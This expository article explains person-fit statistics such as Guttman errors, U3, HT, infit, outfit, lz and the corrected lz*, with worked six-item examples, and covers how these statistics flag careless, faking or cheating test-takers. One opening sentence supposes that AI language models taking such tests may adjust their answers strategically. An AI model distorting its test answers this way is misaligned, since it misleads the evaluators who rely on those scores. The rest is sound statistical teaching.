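# Person-fit statistics and mixture item response models for detecting aberrant responders

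## What item response models expect of a respondent

Person-fit statistics and mixture item response models are statistical methods for finding people whose answers to a test or questionnaire do not reflect the quality it measures. A person-fit statistic measures how well one respondent's answers agree with a measurement model or with other respondents' answers. A mixture item response model is used to look for hidden groups in a sample whose answers follow different rules, such as honest respondents and respondents who distort. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, lists fraud in educational tests and careless answering in surveys among the uses of person-fit methods. Psychologists have also tried both methods on people who fake personality tests. Psychometricians developed these methods for humans, but AI language models can take the same tests and may adjust their answers strategically.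 Whether the methods also work on language models depends a good deal on how closely a language model resembles the respondent that the methods assume.

That description comes from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that give the probability of each answer from properties of the item and a hidden trait of the respondent, such as mathematical ability or conscientiousness. An item is a single question or statement. A respondent's position on the trait is the trait level, written θ (theta). In *Item Response Theory*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trace the foundations to Rasch and to Lord and Novick in the 1960s. Large school surveys such as PISA and many health and personality questionnaires now use these models.

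### The curve for a single item

Take an item with two possible outcomes, right or wrong. (On a questionnaire, "right" stands for the answer that points to more of the trait.) In the two-parameter logistic model the probability of a right answer is

P(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a its discrimination. Difficulty lies on the same scale as the trait: it is the trait level at which a respondent has an even chance of success. Discrimination is the steepness of the curve around that point. With a = 1, a respondent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73 percent of the time and a respondent one unit below it 27 percent. With a = 2 the figures are 88 and 12. The zero point of the scale is a convention, and analysts usually put the average respondent there.

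The Rasch model is the special case in which all items discriminate equally, here with a = 1 throughout. This matters for detecting odd response patterns because Rasch curves never cross, so the items have the same order of difficulty for every respondent. Two-parameter curves with different slopes cross, and Sijtsma and Meijer (2001) state in *The person response function as a tool in person-fit research* that n items with n different slopes have n(n − 1)/2 crossing points. Six items would have 15 crossing points and 16 different orders of difficulty along the trait scale, so which item is easiest would depend on the respondent.

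Rating scales need a model that allows more than two outcomes. The graded response model, introduced in Samejima's *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores* (1968), gives each item one discrimination parameter and several thresholds, one fewer than the number of answer options, so a five-point item has four. Each threshold is the trait level at which a respondent has a 50% chance of choosing that category or a higher one. The probability of choosing a particular category is the probability of choosing it or a higher one, minus the probability of choosing any higher one. As with right-or-wrong items, some answers are unlikely given the respondent's trait level. A respondent low on the trait who chooses the top category for an extreme statement is like a weak student who solves the hardest problem in an exam.

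### From one answer to a whole pattern

A single answer reveals little about a respondent, so item response models use the response pattern, which is the respondent's full set of answers. To do this, they assume local independence, which means that among people at the same trait level, the answer to one item carries no information about the answer to another. Across a whole class, students who solve item 3 also tend to solve item 4, because both answers depend on ability. That association should disappear among students of equal ability, but it remains if the items share something besides the trait, as five questions on the same reading passage do.

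Under local independence, the probability of a whole pattern of answers is the product of the probabilities of each answer. With the answers fixed, this product is a function of θ called the likelihood. One of the most popular person-fit statistics, lz, is a standardised version of the logarithm of the likelihood.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
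| Chance of success at θ = 0 | .88 | .73 | .62 | .38 | .27 | .12 |
| Pattern A | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Pattern B | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | right | right |

For a respondent at trait level 0, pattern A has probability .88 × .73 × .62 × .62 × .73 × .88, or about .16. Pattern B has probability .12 × .27 × .38 × .38 × .27 × .12, or about .00015, which is roughly a thousand times smaller.

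In practice nobody knows θ, so the analyst has to estimate it. The usual procedure takes the item parameters as known from an earlier, larger sample. That sample has to be reasonably free of aberrant answers, which can bias the item parameters too, as *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) points out. With those parameters fixed, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ at which the observed pattern is most probable. Sinharay gives the general equation for it. For Rasch items, the estimate is the trait level at which the expected number of right answers, the sum of the six probabilities, equals the number actually right, and it can be found by trial and error.

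At θ = 0 the six probabilities add up to exactly 3. Three right answers therefore give an estimate of 0, whichever three they are. Four right answers give about 0.96 and two about −0.96. Six right answers give no finite estimate, because the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows. In such cases analysts can assume a distribution of the trait in the population and report the peak (the MAP estimate) or the mean (the EAP estimate) of the resulting distribution for the respondent.

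So patterns A and B have the same score and the same estimate. Under the Rasch model the total score is sufficient for θ, which means that, given the score, the pattern adds no information about the trait level. The pattern does give evidence about whether the model applies to this respondent. There are 20 ways to get three of six items right. Among respondents who answer as the model describes and score three, pattern A occurs in 42 percent of cases and pattern B in about 1 in 2,600, and these shares are the same at every trait level. When items differ in discrimination, the estimate depends somewhat on which items a respondent got right, because each right answer counts in proportion to its item's discrimination. Even then, very different patterns can produce nearly the same estimate.

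Fisher information measures how precisely a set of items locates a trait level, and so indicates how far to trust the estimate. A Rasch item contributes P(1 − P), and a two-parameter item contributes a² times that. At θ = 0, the two middle items of the six contribute .235 each, the easiest and the hardest contribute only .105 each, and the total is 1.07. For long tests, the variance of the estimate is roughly one divided by the information. This test is short, but the formula gives a standard error of about 0.97, which is enough to show that the test can barely separate an average respondent from one a full unit higher.

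An item adds most to the precision of the θ estimate when the respondent has an even chance of answering it correctly. Computerised adaptive tests use this to shorten the test. In a common design that Chen and colleagues describe, the computer chooses the next item by how informative it is at the current estimate of θ. This makes aberrant patterns harder to detect, because if the respondent has an even chance on every item, all patterns are about equally probable and no answer can look out of place. An aberrant respondent is most likely to stand out on very easy and very hard items, which add least to the precision of the estimate.

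### How patterns go wrong

An aberrant pattern is a response pattern produced by a process other than the one the model assumes. *Identifying person misfit using the person backward stepwise reliability curve (PBRC)* lists processes ranging from random guessing and speeding to faking and faulty recall. A teaching paper, *Aberrant Response Patterns and Person-Fit Statistics*, sorts examinees into eight types by whether their scores are too high, too low or either. For detection, the effect on the score matters less than the effect on the order of successes and failures.

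Sijtsma and Meijer, building on earlier work by Trabin and Weiss, draw that order as a curve, the person response function, which gives one person's chance of success as the items get harder and should never rise. Carelessness shows up as too few correct answers on the easy items. A slip on an easy item stands out more when the respondent has a high trait level. Someone at trait level 2 has a 98 percent chance of success on item 1 of the six, so a miss there is surprising, while a respondent at 0 misses it about one time in eight, so the same miss means little. On questionnaires, inattention can produce answers that ignore the content, such as agreeing with both a statement and its opposite. According to *Careless responding detection revisited*, consistent respondents answer in line with their trait level, while careless ones tend to give patterns that are very unlikely at theirs.

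Guessing shows up as correct answers to items that should be too hard for the respondent. Some guessing is normal in a multiple-choice exam, and the three-parameter logistic model allows for it by giving each item a minimum probability of a correct answer, so that even the weakest respondent has, say, a one-in-four chance. A lucky answer that fits this model may therefore look odd under a model without that minimum.

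Advance knowledge of items has a similar effect, since a candidate who has seen leaked questions gets them right whatever their difficulty. Suppose an average respondent would have produced pattern A but knew item 6 beforehand. Four right answers instead of three raise the estimate from 0 to 0.96, and the isolated success on item 6 gives some reason for suspicion. But a candidate who has memorised the whole exam gets a perfect score, which fits the model very well at a high trait level. Copying tends to affect a block of items, where the successes reflect the neighbour's ability instead of the respondent's own. If the two are about equally able, the copier's pattern alone may show nothing unusual, and an investigator would have to compare both papers.

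Faking good means deliberately answering to look better than honest answers would. A job applicant who inflates only some answers produces an uneven pattern, while one who inflates them all equally produces a trait shift, in which the answers look like those of an honest respondent at another trait level. Faking bad means exaggerating symptoms or failing on purpose. Someone who fails on purpose has to guess how a truly impaired person would fail, and may miss easy items too often. Neuropsychologists mostly rely on separate checks to detect this (Block, Reise and colleagues, 2025, *Model-Based Person Fit Statistics Applied to the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale IV*). One is the Test of Memory Malingering, which repeatedly asks the patient which of two things appeared earlier. Blind guessing gets half of these right, so a score far below half is hard to attribute to a bad memory.

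### Misfit without misconduct

An improbable response pattern is much easier to identify than its cause. *A Psychometric Analysis of Raven's Colored Progressive Matrices* describes a person taking a test of reasoning with visual patterns who solved the first three of twelve items, failed items 4 to 6, solved items 7 to 11, which were much harder, and failed the last. The paper attributes this pattern to lucky or informed guessing. That may be right, but a capable person whose attention wandered for three items would leave the same record. Guessing would make the score too high, while inattention would make it too low.

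Several of the eight types of respondent in the teaching paper have done nothing wrong. Some are confused at the start of the test, some miss easy items because they have trouble with its language, and some mark their answers one row off on the sheet. Others are slow. If the items run from easy to hard, a slow respondent who never reaches the end produces the pattern the model expects but gets a score that is too low. By contrast, a student whose school taught the advanced topics but skipped a basic one can answer honestly and still produce an unexpected pattern, solving hard items and missing an easy one.

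Block and colleagues note that large gaps between the parts of an intelligence test may mean a faulty test session or an unusual combination of abilities. In *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research*, Felt, Castaneda and colleagues (2017) analysed a quality-of-life questionnaire from 394 patients treated for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder. No patient's subscale scores stood out, yet a person-fit statistic placed 18 patients beyond a cut-off of ±2. People who suffer badly in one area of life and hardly at all in others can produce such patterns, and Felt and colleagues treat a flag as a reason to look further. Even that may give the flags too much weight, because a statistic with a standard normal distribution falls beyond ±2 by chance about 4.6 percent of the time, or for about 18 people in 394. The comparison is rough, because the statistic they used is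 not normally distributed, but the count alone is no evidence that any of the 18 answered by a different process.

The false-positive rate of a detection method is the share of non-aberrant respondents it flags. Its detection rate, or power, is the share of aberrant respondents it flags. The base rate is the share of all respondents who are aberrant. If 50 of 1,000 test-takers answer carelessly, the base rate is 5 percent. A method that flags 30 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950 has a detection rate of 60 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. A stricter cut-off can lower the detection and false-positive rates but cannot raise either.

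"Aberrant" in these definitions refers to the process behind the answers. A student who misses easy items because of poor English is aberrant, so flagging her paper is a correct detection. Concluding that she cheated would be a separate mistake, which none of the three rates measures. Researchers can compute the rates directly when they simulate the data or instruct some participants to fake, but in a real exam nobody knows which respondents are the 50 aberrant ones.

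## How person-fit statistics score a single response pattern

A detection method has to turn each response pattern into a number before anyone can set a cut-off. The simplest person-fit statistics need only the answers of other people who took the same test, while the rest need an item response model.

The six-item test from the previous section can illustrate both kinds, using the extreme patterns A and B and two less extreme ones, C and D. In pattern C, the respondent passes items 1, 2 and 4, which is pattern A with the responses to the two middle items swapped. In pattern D, the respondent passes items 2, 3 and 6, missing the easiest item but solving the hardest. All four patterns have three right answers and therefore the same estimated trait level, 0.

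### Comparing a respondent with the group

An analyst without an item response model can still order the items by the share of people who pass them. A Guttman error, named after the psychologist Louis Guttman, is a pair of items in which the respondent failed the easier item and passed the harder one. Pattern A contains none. Pattern C contains one, since the respondent failed item 3 and passed item 4. Pattern D contains five, because item 1 forms an error with each of items 2, 3 and 6, and items 4 and 5 each form one with item 6. Pattern B contains 3 × 3 = 9, because each of the three failed items is easier than all three passed items.

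A respondent with S right answers out of n can make at most S(n − S) Guttman errors, which is nine for three right answers out of six and five for one right answer out of six. *PerFit* (Tendeiro, 2025), the manual for a software package for person-fit analysis, describes a normed count that divides the errors by this maximum and so runs from 0 to 1. The normed count is undefined for a respondent who gets everything right or everything wrong, because the maximum is then zero. One dataset in the package comes from 866 Dutch adolescents who filled in a 28-item scale about feelings of inadequacy. It leaves out the 60 who agreed with every statement or with none, including anyone who denied every weakness on the scale, truthfully or not.

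A simple count treats all Guttman errors alike, although failing a very easy item and passing a very hard one is odder than swapping two items of similar difficulty. Van der Flier's statistic U3 takes this into account. It gives each item a weight equal to the log-odds of passing it, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of the group who passed. If W is the sum of the weights of the items a respondent passed, then

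U3 = (W_max − W) / (W_max − W_min)

where W_max and W_min are the largest and smallest sums possible with that number of right answers. U3 is 0 when the respondent passed exactly the easiest items and 1 when the respondent passed exactly the hardest.

Suppose the rest of the group is a large number of people at trait level 0. The share who pass each item is then the chance of success in the earlier table, and the six weights are 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −2. The weights for three correct answers can sum to between −3.5 and 3.5. Pattern D has a sum of 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, so its U3 is 4/7, or 0.57, while pattern C's is 0.14. U3 can also differ between patterns with the same number of Guttman errors. A respondent who passes items 1, 3 and 5 makes three errors, as does one who passes items 2, 3 and 4, but U3 is 0.29 for the first and 0.36 for the second, who missed the easiest item.

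The HT coefficient, which Sijtsma proposed in 1986, compares the respondent directly with each other person in the group. For each comparison, the analyst computes the covariance between the two people's answers, which is positive when they tend to succeed on the same items. HT is the sum of these covariances divided by the largest sum that everyone's total scores would allow. A value near 0 means that the respondent's successes are unrelated to other people's, and a negative value means that the respondent tends to pass items that others fail. In the group just described, HT is 0.66 for pattern A, −0.02 for pattern D and −0.66 for pattern B. Even a perfectly ordered pattern scores below 1 here because the other people's answers include slips and lucky guesses.

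So the same answers can get a different HT in a different group, because the standard is whatever most people in the group did. The same is true of the other group-based statistics. If half of an exam class has seen the hardest questions in advance, those questions no longer look hard, and a cheater's answers look less unusual. Group-based statistics do take little computation and need no parametric model, and Tendeiro notes that HT did relatively well in several simulation studies.

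### Infit and outfit

Model-based statistics start from the gap between an answer and its expected value. Let X be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let P be the model's probability of a right answer at the respondent's trait level. The residual is X − P, and its variance is P(1 − P). Linacre and Wright (1994), in *Dichotomous Infit and Outfit Mean-Square Fit Statistics*, give two ways to combine the residuals under the Rasch model:

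outfit = (1/n) Σ (X − P)² / (P(1 − P))

infit = Σ (X − P)² / Σ P(1 − P)

Outfit and infit both have an expected value of 1 if the model holds, and higher values indicate more unexpected responses. Outfit divides each squared residual by its variance before averaging, so an unexpected response to a very easy or very hard item increases it greatly. An average respondent who passes item 1 of the six adds 0.14 to the outfit sum, and one who fails it adds 7.4. In pattern D, items 1 and 6 account for 88 percent of the sum. Infit divides the sum of the squared residuals by the sum of their variances, which gives more influence to items near the respondent's level.

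Linacre and Wright show the contrast between outfit and infit with a set of response patterns on 16 items, ordered from easy to hard. A respondent who misses the easiest item but passes the next eight has an outfit of 3.8 and an infit of 1.0. A respondent who passes items 1 to 4, fails 5 to 8, passes 9 to 12 and fails the rest, a pattern they label "special knowledge", has an outfit of 0.9 and an infit of 1.3. Outfit is high after one careless slip but not after four consecutive failures in the middle of the test, though those failures are better evidence of what the respondent knows. Infit rises only slightly for that pattern.

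Linacre (2002), in *What do Infit and Outfit, Mean-square and Standardized mean?*, treats mean squares between 0.5 and 1.5 as productive for measurement and those above 2 as damaging, but warns that one or two answers may be enough to push a value above 2. The effect of a single answer depends heavily on test length. Failing item 1 adds 1.2 to an average respondent's outfit on a six-item test, but would add only 0.12 on a sixty-item test. A fixed limit is therefore a poor basis for accusing anyone, and software often converts the mean squares to approximate z-scores instead.

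Linacre also recommends replacing suspicious answers with missing values and estimating the trait level again. Without items 1 and 6, the respondent with pattern D has two right answers on four items placed evenly around 0, and the estimate stays at 0. The two odd answers had cancelled each other out, so they did not distort the original estimate.

### The log-likelihood and lz

The likelihood offers a more direct measure, since it is already the probability of the whole pattern. Levine and Rubin (1979) took its logarithm at the respondent's estimated ability as an index of how well the pattern fits. Written out, the log-likelihood is

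l = Σ [X ln P + (1 − X) ln(1 − P)]

The log-likelihood of a response pattern is the sum, across items, of the log probability of the answer the respondent gave. At trait level 0, it is −1.83 for pattern A and −8.83 for pattern B. This gap of 7 corresponds to the thousandfold difference in probability.

The normal range of l changes with the trait level. Drasgow, Levine and Williams (1984), in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*, computed l for 464 examinees who had taken the verbal section of the SAT, an American college admission test, and whom they had no particular reason to suspect. The average was about −36 among examinees with estimated abilities below −1.62 and about −42 among those near −1, and above that it rose with ability. A weak examinee and a middling one with the same log-likelihood therefore do not fit the model equally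 well. Some of this variation is mathematical, because when most items are far too easy for someone, most answers are nearly certain and the logarithms of their probabilities are close to zero. On the six-item test, the expected log-likelihood is −3.22 at trait level 0 and −2.30 at trait level 2. Skipped questions also make values of l harder to compare, because examinees who omit different items have in effect taken different tests.

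Drasgow and colleagues responded by standardising. They subtracted the value that the model expects at the respondent's trait level and divided by the standard deviation at that level. The result is lz, which takes only a few lines to derive. Start by collecting the terms that contain X:

l = Σ [X ln(P / (1 − P)) + ln(1 − P)]

The second term is the same whatever the respondent answered. The expected value of X is P, so the expected log-likelihood is the same expression with P in place of X. In the subtraction the second term drops out:

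l − E(l) = Σ (X − P) ln(P / (1 − P))

This is a weighted sum of answer minus expected answer, and the weight of each item is the log-odds of success on it. Under local independence the variances of the items simply add up:

Var(l) = Σ P(1 − P) [ln(P / (1 − P))]²

and lz is the weighted sum divided by the square root of this variance. Sinharay uses the same form. Under the Rasch model the log-odds are just θ − b, the distance between the respondent and the item.

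| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of success at θ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |
| Contribution if right | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 | −0.31 | −0.73 | −1.76 |
| Contribution if wrong | −1.76 | −0.73 | −0.31 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

An expected answer raises the sum slightly, and an unexpected one lowers it, sharply if the item was very easy or very hard. The six contributions add up to 1.39 for pattern A and −5.61 for pattern B. Subtracting the expected log-likelihood, −3.22, from the observed log-likelihoods, −1.83 and −8.83, gives the same sums. The variance is 1.35, so the standard deviation is 1.16. Dividing each sum by the standard deviation gives an lz of about 1.2 for pattern A and about −4.8 for pattern B.

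If a respondent has an even chance of answering an item correctly, the log-odds are zero, so the item contributes nothing to the statistic whether the answer is right or wrong. This is why person-fit statistics are weak on adaptive tests, where the computer keeps choosing such items.

| | A | C | D | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items passed | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 6 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Guttman errors | 0 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
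| U3 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 1 |
| HT | 0.66 | 0.44 | −0.02 | −0.66 |
| Outfit | 0.37 | 0.72 | 2.79 | 3.92 |
| Infit | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.85 | 3.16 |
| Log-likelihood | −1.83 | −2.83 | −5.83 | −8.83 |
| lz | 1.2 | 0.3 | −2.2 | −4.8 |

All seven measures put the four patterns in the same order, partly because some of them are closely related. Infit and outfit belong to the same family as lz, as Sinharay points out, but use different weights. For a right-or-wrong item, (X − P)² equals P(1 − P) + (X − P)(1 − 2P). Apart from a constant, infit is therefore a sum of residuals weighted by 1 − 2P, and outfit divides that weight by P(1 − P). (The signs are the reverse of those in lz, because high values of infit and outfit mean misfit.) An item that the respondent has an 88 percent chance of passing weighs about three times as much in infit as one with a 62 percent chance, four times as much in lz and seven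 times as much in outfit. For right-or-wrong items, then, the weighting in lz falls between those in infit and outfit. Which of the three works best depends on which items have the aberrant answers.

If the model holds, the trait level is known and the test is long, lz approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so an analyst who accepts a 5 percent false-positive rate would flag values below −1.65. In practice, analysts have to estimate the trait level, and the corrected version lz* accounts for this. With six items, the normal distribution is a rough approximation at best.

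### Answers that fit too well

A high positive lz means that the answers are more regular than the model predicts, as when a respondent never departs from the order of difficulty. An item response model treats answers as partly due to chance, so it predicts that an average respondent will occasionally fail an easy item such as item 1 or pass a hard one such as item 6.

Linacre and Wright illustrate the objection to such patterns by splitting the test in two. Pattern A then becomes a perfect score on an easy test and a zero on a hard one, so the estimated trait level is infinitely high on the first and infinitely low on the second. They suggest that a sharp boundary between success and failure might reflect, for example, a time limit or the curriculum. The slow respondent who never reaches the end of an exam produces this kind of boundary and gets an excellent lz.

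Analysts nevertheless rarely flag high values. Tendeiro's manual treats only small values of lz as possible signs of aberrant answering. One reason is that lz can fall much further below zero than it can rise above it. Pattern A is the most regular pattern that a respondent with three right answers can produce, and its lz is only 1.2. Another reason is that high values do less harm. According to Linacre and Wright, low infit and outfit values, which correspond to a high lz, make a measurement less precise but do not change its meaning. They make an exception for obvious duplication, such as a repeated question or an answer form scanned twice.

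That convention is sensible for carelessness and guessing, which make answers less regular, but it does not detect a respondent who knows which items are hard and distorts their answers to match the order of difficulty.

### Rating scales and several subscales

Most personality questionnaires use rating scales, and the log-likelihood extends to them with little change. Each item still adds the logarithm of the probability of the chosen answer, except that there are now several probabilities per item instead of two. If P_ij is the probability that a respondent at this trait level chooses category j of item i, then item i has an expected contribution of

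E_i = Σ_j P_ij ln P_ij

and a variance of Σ_j P_ij (ln P_ij)² − E_i². The analyst adds up the chosen logarithms, subtracts the sum of the expected values and divides by the square root of the summed variances.

Suppose the model gives a respondent probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.25 for the five responses to a statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The expected contribution to the log-likelihood is −1.42. Choosing "agree", the most likely option, contributes −0.92, which is 0.5 higher than expected. Choosing "strongly disagree" contributes −3.00, about 1.6 lower than expected. One such answer is no cause for concern, but many would produce a very low lz.

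Drasgow and colleagues developed this version for multiple-choice exams. It also takes into account which wrong option an examinee chose, and it treats a skipped question as another option. To estimate the probabilities, they sorted 49,470 SAT examinees into 25 ability groups and recorded the share of each group that chose each option on the 85 items. Including the wrong options helped detect examinees whose scores were too low, but the right-or-wrong version was better at detecting scores that were too high.

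Guttman errors can also be counted on rating scales. The analyst treats an item with five categories as four steps and orders the steps of all items by how many people take them. A respondent makes an error by taking a hard step on one item without taking an easier step on another. Strongly agreeing with a statement that few people endorse, while rejecting one that nearly everyone accepts, produces several errors.

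A questionnaire often measures several traits, with perhaps ten items for each. Ten items give a person-fit statistic little to work with, so it makes sense to combine the subscales. Each subscale gets its own trait estimate and its own log-likelihood l_s. If answers on different subscales are independent once the traits are given, the parts can again be added:

lz (all subscales) = Σ_s [l_s − E(l_s)] / √(Σ_s Var(l_s))

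Suppose a respondent has an lz of −1 on each of five subscales with equal variances. None of these values is unusual alone, but the combined value is −5/√5, or about −2.2. Combining subscales can also mask misfit on one of them. A respondent with −3 on one subscale and +0.5 on the other four has a combined value of only about −0.4, although the −3 is worth examining.

Estimating a separate trait level for each area also affects who gets flagged. A patient whose complaints vary greatly between areas may look inconsistent if the analyst treats the whole questionnaire as one scale, but fit very well with separate trait levels.

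### Where in the test the misfit lies

All of these statistics reduce a response pattern to one number, so a low lz does not show whether the respondent was careless on the easy items or had help with the hard ones. The person response function keeps that information. Nobody can observe a person's chance of success on a single item, so Sijtsma and Meijer estimate it over blocks of items. They order the items from easiest to hardest by the share of people who pass them, split them into equal-sized blocks and compute the respondent's proportion of right answers in each. The proportions should not rise from one block to the next.

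They also supply a test for a rise in right answers between neighbouring blocks of items. In their example, a respondent passes 3 of the 10 easiest items and 8 of the next 10, for a total of 11 right answers. If all 20 items were equally difficult, every way of distributing the 11 right answers would be equally probable, and the probability that 3 or fewer fall in the first block would be 0.035. But the items in the first block are easier, so the true probability is at most 0.035 and probably lower. The rise is therefore significant at the 5 percent level. Because the calculation gives only an upper limit, it can't show whether the rise is also significant at the 1 percent level.

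The argument requires item curves that do not cross. If the curves cross, or if the items measure more than one trait, the function can rise even for an honest respondent. In simulations by Sijtsma and Meijer, mild crossing hardly changed the results.

The size of the blocks matters more. If pattern D is split into two blocks of three items, the respondent passes two of the easy items and one of the hard ones, and the function falls as it should. If it is split into three blocks of two, the respondent passes one item in each and the function is flat. The function doesn't rise in either case, even though an lz of −2.2 indicates misfit. Likewise, when Sijtsma and Meijer simulated carelessness on the five easiest items of a 40-item test, comparing the two halves almost never revealed it, because the five careless answers shared a block with fifteen normal ones. Blocks of five revealed it far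 more often.

An analyst who already suspects a particular problem, such as lost concentration towards the end of the test, can test the relevant block of items directly. Otherwise, the analyst can first use a statistic for the whole pattern, such as a standardised U3, and then draw the person response function, with several block sizes, only for the respondents it flags. *Global, local and graphical person-fit analysis using person response functions* (Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer, 2005) also combines whole-pattern statistics with graphs and local tests. Trying several block sizes means making more comparisons, which makes it more likely that one of them looks significant by chance. Eight blocks alone give seven neighbouring pairs to compare.

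## False positives and the null distribution of person-fit statistics

Flagging every lz below −1.65 gives a false-positive rate of 5 percent only if lz has a standard normal distribution among respondents who answer as the model describes. A statistic's distribution among such respondents is its null distribution. Molenaar and Hoijtink (1990), in *The Many Null Distributions of Person Fit Indices*, argue that analysts cannot use a person-fit index to classify respondents satisfactorily unless they know its null distribution. They also found that this distribution varies considerably with trait level. A single cut-off can therefore be too strict for weak students and too lenient for strong ones, or the reverse.

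### How estimating the trait level shrinks lz

Analysts compute lz at a trait level estimated from the same answers. If a student at trait level 1 fails two easy items through bad luck, the failures lower the estimate, and at that lower estimate they are less surprising than at level 1. As a result, lz varies less among honest respondents than a standard normal variable does, and fewer than 5 percent of them fall below −1.65. The estimates of aberrant respondents shift in the same way, so the method also fails to flag some of them.

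The size of the effect takes a short derivation. Let W(θ) be the numerator of lz, the sum of (X − P)w over the items, where w is the log-odds of success. Moving from the true trait level θ to the estimate θ̂ changes the numerator to approximately

W(θ̂) ≈ W(θ) − (θ̂ − θ) Σ P′w

where P′ is the slope of the item's curve. (The weights w change too, but on a long test that effect averages out.) The estimation error is itself a function of the answers:

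θ̂ − θ ≈ l′(θ) / I(θ)

Here I is the Fisher information and l′ is the slope of the log-likelihood at the true trait level. For Rasch items, l′ is simply the number of right answers minus the expected number. The variance of l′ is I, and its covariance with W is Σ P′w. Substituting the second line into the first and taking the variance subtracts (Σ P′w)²/I twice, because of the covariance, and adds it back once. Since 1/I is approximately the variance of the estimate,

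corrected variance = Σ w²P(1 − P) − Var(θ̂) (Σ P′w)²

The first term is the variance that lz uses. The second is never negative, so that variance is never too small and is usually too large. Dividing W(θ̂) by the square root of the corrected variance gives lz*.

Tom Snijders published this correction in 2001 for a class of person-fit statistics that includes infit and outfit, but his form uses a second set of weights, which requires several more definitions. The simpler form comes from the corrected version of Sinharay's article, dated October 2026. The version the journal first published contained an error.

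On the six-item test the correction works out as follows.

| Trait level | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance used in lz | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.66 |
| Σ P′w | 0 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Variance of the estimate (1/I) | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.37 |
| Corrected variance | 1.35 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| lz* divided by lz | 1 | 1.10 | 1.46 |

At trait level 0, the log-odds of the three easy items cancel those of the three hard ones, so lz needs no correction. At level 1, lz understates misfit by about a tenth. At level 2, it understates misfit by about a third, so an lz of −1.5, which looks unremarkable, becomes an lz* of −2.2. According to Sinharay, the correction grows at extreme trait levels because the trait estimate becomes less precise and because most of the log-odds take the same sign and no longer cancel. For example, on a test of 50 Rasch items with difficulties spread evenly from −2 to 2, a respondent at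 0 has a better than even chance of success on 25 items, while a respondent at 2 has one on 49.

### Short tests and the lower tail

The correction fixes the variance but not the shape of the distribution. Because lz can fall much further than it can rise, it has a long lower tail. This asymmetry gradually shrinks as the number of items grows. The skewness of lz for an average respondent is −0.94 on the six-item test and would be −0.30 on a sixty-item test of the same kind, compared with 0 for a normal distribution.

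The Rasch model determines how common each response pattern is among honest respondents with the same score, so the false-positive rates on the six-item test can be calculated exactly. Among honest respondents with three right answers, 4.0 percent have an lz below −1.65 and 1.7 percent have one below −2.33, compared with the 5 percent and 1 percent predicted by the normal distribution. The trait estimate for these respondents is 0, so the variance needs no correction and the errors come from the small number of items. The stricter cut-off flags more honest respondents than the intended 1 percent, although an exam board might choose it to protect them.

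For four right answers, the ability estimate is 0.96. At the 5 percent level, the uncorrected lz flags 3.1 percent of honest respondents and the corrected lz* flags 9.1 percent. The whole increase comes from three response patterns: missing items 1 and 6, items 2 and 5, or items 3 and 4. All three have an lz of −1.57, just above the cut-off, and an lz* of −1.71, just below it. A six-item test has so few possible patterns that a small change in the statistic can move a large group across the cut-off.

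False positive rates are closer to the nominal level on longer tests, but still not exact. Gorney, Sinharay and Eckerly (2024), in *Efficient Corrections for Standardized Person-Fit Statistics*, simulated a million response patterns for each of three test lengths (12, 36 and 72 items), with 90 percent of respondents answering honestly. The uncorrected lz consistently flagged fewer honest respondents than it should. At the 10 percent level, lz* came closer to the target without exceeding it, but at 1, 2 and 5 percent it often flagged too many. The reduced variance of lz therefore partly offsets the extra false positives caused by its long lower tail, and correcting the variance removes that offset.

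Sinharay attributes some of the excess to a mistake in how people compute lz*. Unless the trait estimate is the maximum-likelihood one, Snijders's formula adds a term to the numerator, which treats the average of W(θ̂) as nonzero. Sinharay shows that on long tests the average is zero, so the term is unnecessary. Snijders's paper was ambiguous because one equation implies an average of zero and another does not. The second version appears in a textbook, journal articles and PerFit, the software that Tendeiro's manual describes.

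To see how much this matters, Sinharay used the three-parameter model to simulate 1,000 data sets of 1,000 honest examinees at each of the same three test lengths. The table gives the percentage of examinees flagged. The weighted-likelihood estimate is a variant of the maximum-likelihood estimate that stays finite even for a perfect score.

| | 12 items, 1% level | 12 items, 5% level | 36 items, 1% level | 36 items, 5% level | 72 items, 1% level | 72 items, 5% level |
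|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lz*, maximum likelihood | 1.7 | 5.8 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| lz*, weighted likelihood, with the extra term | 1.6 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 5.0 |
| lz*, weighted likelihood, without it | 1.2 | 4.2 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

On a 12-item test at the 1 percent level, dropping the term prevents about 4 false positives per 1,000 honest examinees. But the term cannot be the whole explanation, because it is zero for the maximum-likelihood estimate, which has the highest false-positive rates in the table. The simulation therefore supports Sinharay's practical advice, to use the weighted-likelihood or EAP estimate and leave the term out, better than it supports the idea that the term is the main cause of false positives on short tests.

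Gorney and colleagues deal with the lower tail directly. Their best-performing method calculates the skewness γ from the item parameters and adjusts the statistic:

adjusted value = lz* − γ(lz*² − 1)/12

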